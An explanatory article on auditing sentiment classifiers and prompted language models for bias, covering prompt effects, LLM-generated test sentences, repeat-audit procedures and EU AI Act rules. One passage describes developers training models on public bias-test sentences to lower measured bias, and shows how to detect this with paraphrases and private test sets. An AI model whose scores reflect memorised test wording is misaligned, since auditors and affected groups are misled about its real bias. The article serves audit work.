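Companies can now classify sentiment by giving a large language model an instruction such as "Label this review positive, neutral or negative". With a classifier trained for the purpose, an auditor can often inspect the labelled dataset, change it and retrain the model to see whether the bias changes. A company that prompts a model may have no training set of its own, and may use its sentiment dataset only to check the model's answers. Rebalancing that dataset would then change the measured accuracy but not the model.

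An audit of a prompted model also tests the prompt. If a company removes "neutral" from the list of labels, the model has to label "I saw my mom in the market" positive or negative, which could reveal a gap between "mom" and "dad" sentences that the earlier prompt concealed. Translating the instruction, adding examples or reordering the labels could also change the results.

Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) give a good example of how to control for answer order in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*. They asked 11 language models to rate descriptions of people on numbered scales, then repeated the questions with the labels reversed. They also collected 200 answers to each description. They grouped these answers by description when calculating uncertainty, because 200 answers to one description reveal little about how the model would rate another.

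The model version matters as much as the prompt. A developer can update the model behind a product name, so an auditor should record the exact version and date. Sun's audit covered models including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all released in 2024. It is still informative about them, but their developers have since released several newer generations.

### Public sentences and recognisable tests

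Kiritchenko and Mohammad kept the purpose of their test sentences secret until the 2018 competition ended. The sentences are now public, and developers build pretraining datasets largely from public web pages. A model may have seen both the sentences and papers explaining that the two versions should get the same score. Developers could also deliberately train a model on the sentences to reduce its measured bias.

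Many bias tests consist of sentence pairs without labels, so a model that has read them in pretraining hasn't seen any answers and may gain nothing. It is hard to tell because most developers don't publish their training data, and there is no good measurement of how much exposure has changed the results of sentiment audits. Contamination is a plausible risk but not an established cause of low scores.

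There is better evidence that language models react to explicit identity terms. In one task, Weeber and colleagues asked people and models to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely a German landlord would be to invite an applicant to view a property. People rated trans women 0.21 points lower than men who aren't trans. The base version of the largest Llama model, which had no training in following instructions, rated them 0.18 lower, while the instruction-tuned version rated them 0.05 higher.

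Weeber and colleagues suggest that developers' later training teaches models to respond favourably to words such as "trans", much as people give socially acceptable answers in surveys. This fits the Llama result, but the base version of Mistral already rated trans women 0.17 higher, so later training can't be the whole explanation. The researchers didn't train any models to test the idea.

The models were then tested for remaining prejudice with BBQ, a multiple-choice test in which many questions lack the information needed for an answer. Stereotyped answers were still common. The instruction-tuned Mistral model scored 15.5 for gender identity, where 0 means no preference, although it had favoured trans women as tenants in the other test. The large Llama model scored only 1.4 for gender identity but 32.1 for age. The mismatch between tests is therefore clear in some models and slight in others.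 BBQ also names the groups, so explicit wording alone can't explain the difference.

If a sentiment system gives higher scores to every text containing an identity term such as "trans", including real reviews, a test that shows this has correctly detected a favourable bias. The result is misleading only if the system behaves differently outside the test or when the group is signalled in another way. An auditor can check for both by inserting the same identity terms into unpublished customer reviews, and by comparing the scores with those for names or vocabulary that imply the group.

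### Test cases written by a language model

Writing new sentences for every audit is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues (2025), in *BTC-SAM*, present a method that needs only a type of bias and a list of groups. For gender, it works like this:

1. The user enters "he" and "she", and a language model lists ideas that stereotypes connect with each, such as "engineer" and "nurturer".
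2. The model writes sentences about these ideas, for example one about a woman who always puts her family's well-being first.
3. It rewrites each sentence for the other group and changes nothing else.
4. It produces variations with different words, opposite sentiments, different grammar and new subjects, and makes a matching version of each.
5. A program discards sentences that stayed the same when the group changed, and people check the rest.

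The opposite sentiments are needed because 78% to 93% of the model's original sentences were positive. A test with only positive sentences could miss a system that treats complaints differently depending on who they are about.

The researchers used GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model to generate English sentences on age, disability, gender, nationality, race, religion and sexual orientation, then tested 14 sentiment models. The GPT-3.5 sentences contained 5,693 different words or word fragments, compared with 135 in the Equity Evaluation Corpus, and averaged 22 words instead of seven. Some variations exposed differences that the original sentences had not. For instance, some models scored the male and female versions differently when "He immersed himself in coding" was changed to "Immersed in coding, he".

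It is less clear that the generated sentences find bias better. Kardkovács and colleagues counted a case as failed if any two of its versions differed by more than 0.2 in score. For gender, 5.8% of the generated cases failed on average, against 4.7% in the Equity Evaluation Corpus. For race, the figures were 11.2% and 7.2%, but that comparison is unfair because the older corpus compares two versions at a time, while the new test has five racial groups and so up to ten pairs per case, any of which can cause a failure.

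Faulty pairs can also raise the failure rate. One generated case had a young Christian training for basketball, a Jewish athlete for the Maccabiah Games and a Muslim athlete for kabaddi, a South Asian contact sport. A difference in scores could come from the sport instead of the religion. In another case, the model was supposed to replace a Latino identity with a white one and wrote "American", as if Latinos weren't American. It also linked Ramadan with Sikhs.

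Automatic checks removed 1,279 cases, and two of the researchers rejected another 635 by hand. (The paper reports 2,248 discarded cases in total, which doesn't match the sum.) Manual checking can remove bad sentences but can't easily reveal stereotypes that the model left out. GPT-3.5 supplied 341 stereotype-related terms and Llama only 174, so the choice of model affected what the test covered. The researchers' argument that it doesn't matter which model writes the sentences, as long as the sentences are valid, therefore seems too optimistic.

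A model asked for prejudices about Bengali Buddhists could easily translate American ones, and this problem is likely to be worse in languages with less training text. People from the group should therefore write the list of subjects before they see the model's suggestions, and use the model mainly to vary the wording.

### A procedure for repeated audits

An auditor needs two sets of sentences. The first stays the same from year to year, including its names and spelling, so that changes in the results reflect changes in the system. The second is written for each audit and stays private until the audit is over. It covers recent slang, newly important groups and phrasings that the developer can't have prepared for. After the audit, the auditor can publish the second set for others to check, then write a new one for the next audit. With a hosted model, even private sentences pass through the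 developer's computers, so the auditor should obtain an agreement that the developer won't train on them.

Native speakers should review both sets, ideally people who live in the country concerned. For the four-language audit, Sun translated only the search terms used to find Reddit posts. Three native speakers judged each of 26,020 candidate posts, and Sun kept the roughly two-thirds they all agreed on. Requiring full agreement removes doubtful sentences, but it may also remove those that only a minority would recognise as offensive, so an auditor should also review the rejected sentences.

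Reviewers can also spot grammar that reveals the answer. In Spanish, "Ella es" ("she is") indicates *ingeniera*, the feminine word for engineer. Sun's test left both the person and the occupation blank, so models had to choose between complete masculine and feminine pairs.

Before running the audit, the auditor should write down the measure, the groups and the largest acceptable gap. Kardkovács and colleagues used a limit of 0.2 for a single case but also cited a proposed limit of 0.05. Choosing between these limits after seeing the results could determine whether many systems pass. The auditor also needs several runs, because trained models vary with the random seed and prompted models can vary from one answer to the next. Sun recorded refusals, unusable answers and repeated attempts separately from the valid answers.

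The records should also include the model version, prompt, settings, date, test sentences and raw outputs. If the licence allows it, the auditor should keep a copy of the model.

Thomas and colleagues found that old results became less useful gradually, with no sudden expiry date. Any fixed interval between audits is therefore a judgement. A yearly audit is a reasonable default for a system that reads social media, with extra tests after certain events:

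| Event | What to test |
|---|---|
| New model version, retraining or changed prompt | Both sets of sentences, on the old and new systems |
| New language, country or type of text | New sentences reviewed by local speakers, and real labelled texts |
| Sharp fall in familiarity, or reports of new slang | Recently written texts with new labels |
| War, attack or political dispute involving a group | Sentences about that group and comparable groups |
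| Publication or leak of the private sentences | A replacement set |

New labelled texts will usually be the hardest part of a repeat audit to obtain. *The temporal persistence of generative language models* identifies the shortage of such texts as a limit on retraining sentiment systems, and the same shortage limits audits.

### Telling a changed model from a changed test

Suppose an auditor tests model A in January and finds a mean score gap of 0.05 against a minority, on a scale from 0 to 1. In December the company has switched to model B, and new sentences give a gap of 0.09. The company appears to have bought a more biased model. To find out, the auditor runs both models on both sets of sentences:

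| | January sentences | December sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Model B | 0.06 | 0.09 |

The total increase of 0.04 has two parts:

change of model = 0.06 − 0.05 = 0.01

change of sentences = 0.09 − 0.06 = 0.03

Three-quarters of the increase came from the change in sentences. Model A also does worse on the new ones, so they probably contain something the January set lacked, such as newer slang. If the gap typically varies by 0.01 between runs of the same model, there is no good evidence that Model B is more biased than Model A.

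Suppose that model B's gap on the January sentences had been 0.01 instead of 0.06. B would look much better than A on those sentences but still slightly worse on the December ones. One explanation is that the January sentences, which had been public for months, entered B's training data. The auditor could test this by paraphrasing them but keeping the names and emotion words. If B's gap returned to about 0.06 on the paraphrases while A's stayed near 0.05, B's improvement would be specific to the published wording.

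If the developer had already withdrawn model A, the auditor would have no result for it on the December sentences. B would appear from the other three figures to have reduced bias by 0.04, and the auditor could not tell that the improvement disappears on new text. It is therefore worth running new sentences on an old model before the developer withdraws it.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of "high-risk" systems to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that are likely to affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and evaluating workers. A tool that summarises hotel reviews wouldn't normally qualify, but it might if the hotel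 used its sentiment scores to assess individual staff. The Act doesn't specify a formula for measuring bias or an acceptable gap in scores between groups.

Testing for bias can require information that the law protects. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of data revealing a person's ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health or sexual orientation. The 2024 text of the AI Act allows developers of high-risk systems to use such data when it is strictly necessary to find and correct bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. Developers must limit access, keep the data from other organisations, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

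Counterfactual pairs avoid most of these restrictions because their sentences describe invented people. The restrictions matter much more when an auditor compares accuracy for real writers or records annotators' backgrounds. Gender and age aren't among the specially protected categories, but ordinary data protection rules still apply to them.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them and extending to other AI systems the permission to use sensitive data for bias testing. Anyone planning an audit should therefore check the current consolidated text for any amendments adopted in 2026.

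Sentiment analysis of text alone doesn't count as emotion recognition under the Act's 2024 definition, which covers only systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data such as faces or voices. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 also exclude systems that analyse written content. The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces, such as a call centre judging its employees' moods from their voices, except for medical or safety reasons. A text-only system can still be high-risk because of its use, so a company that scores the sentiment of job applicants' letters still has a duty to examine bias.
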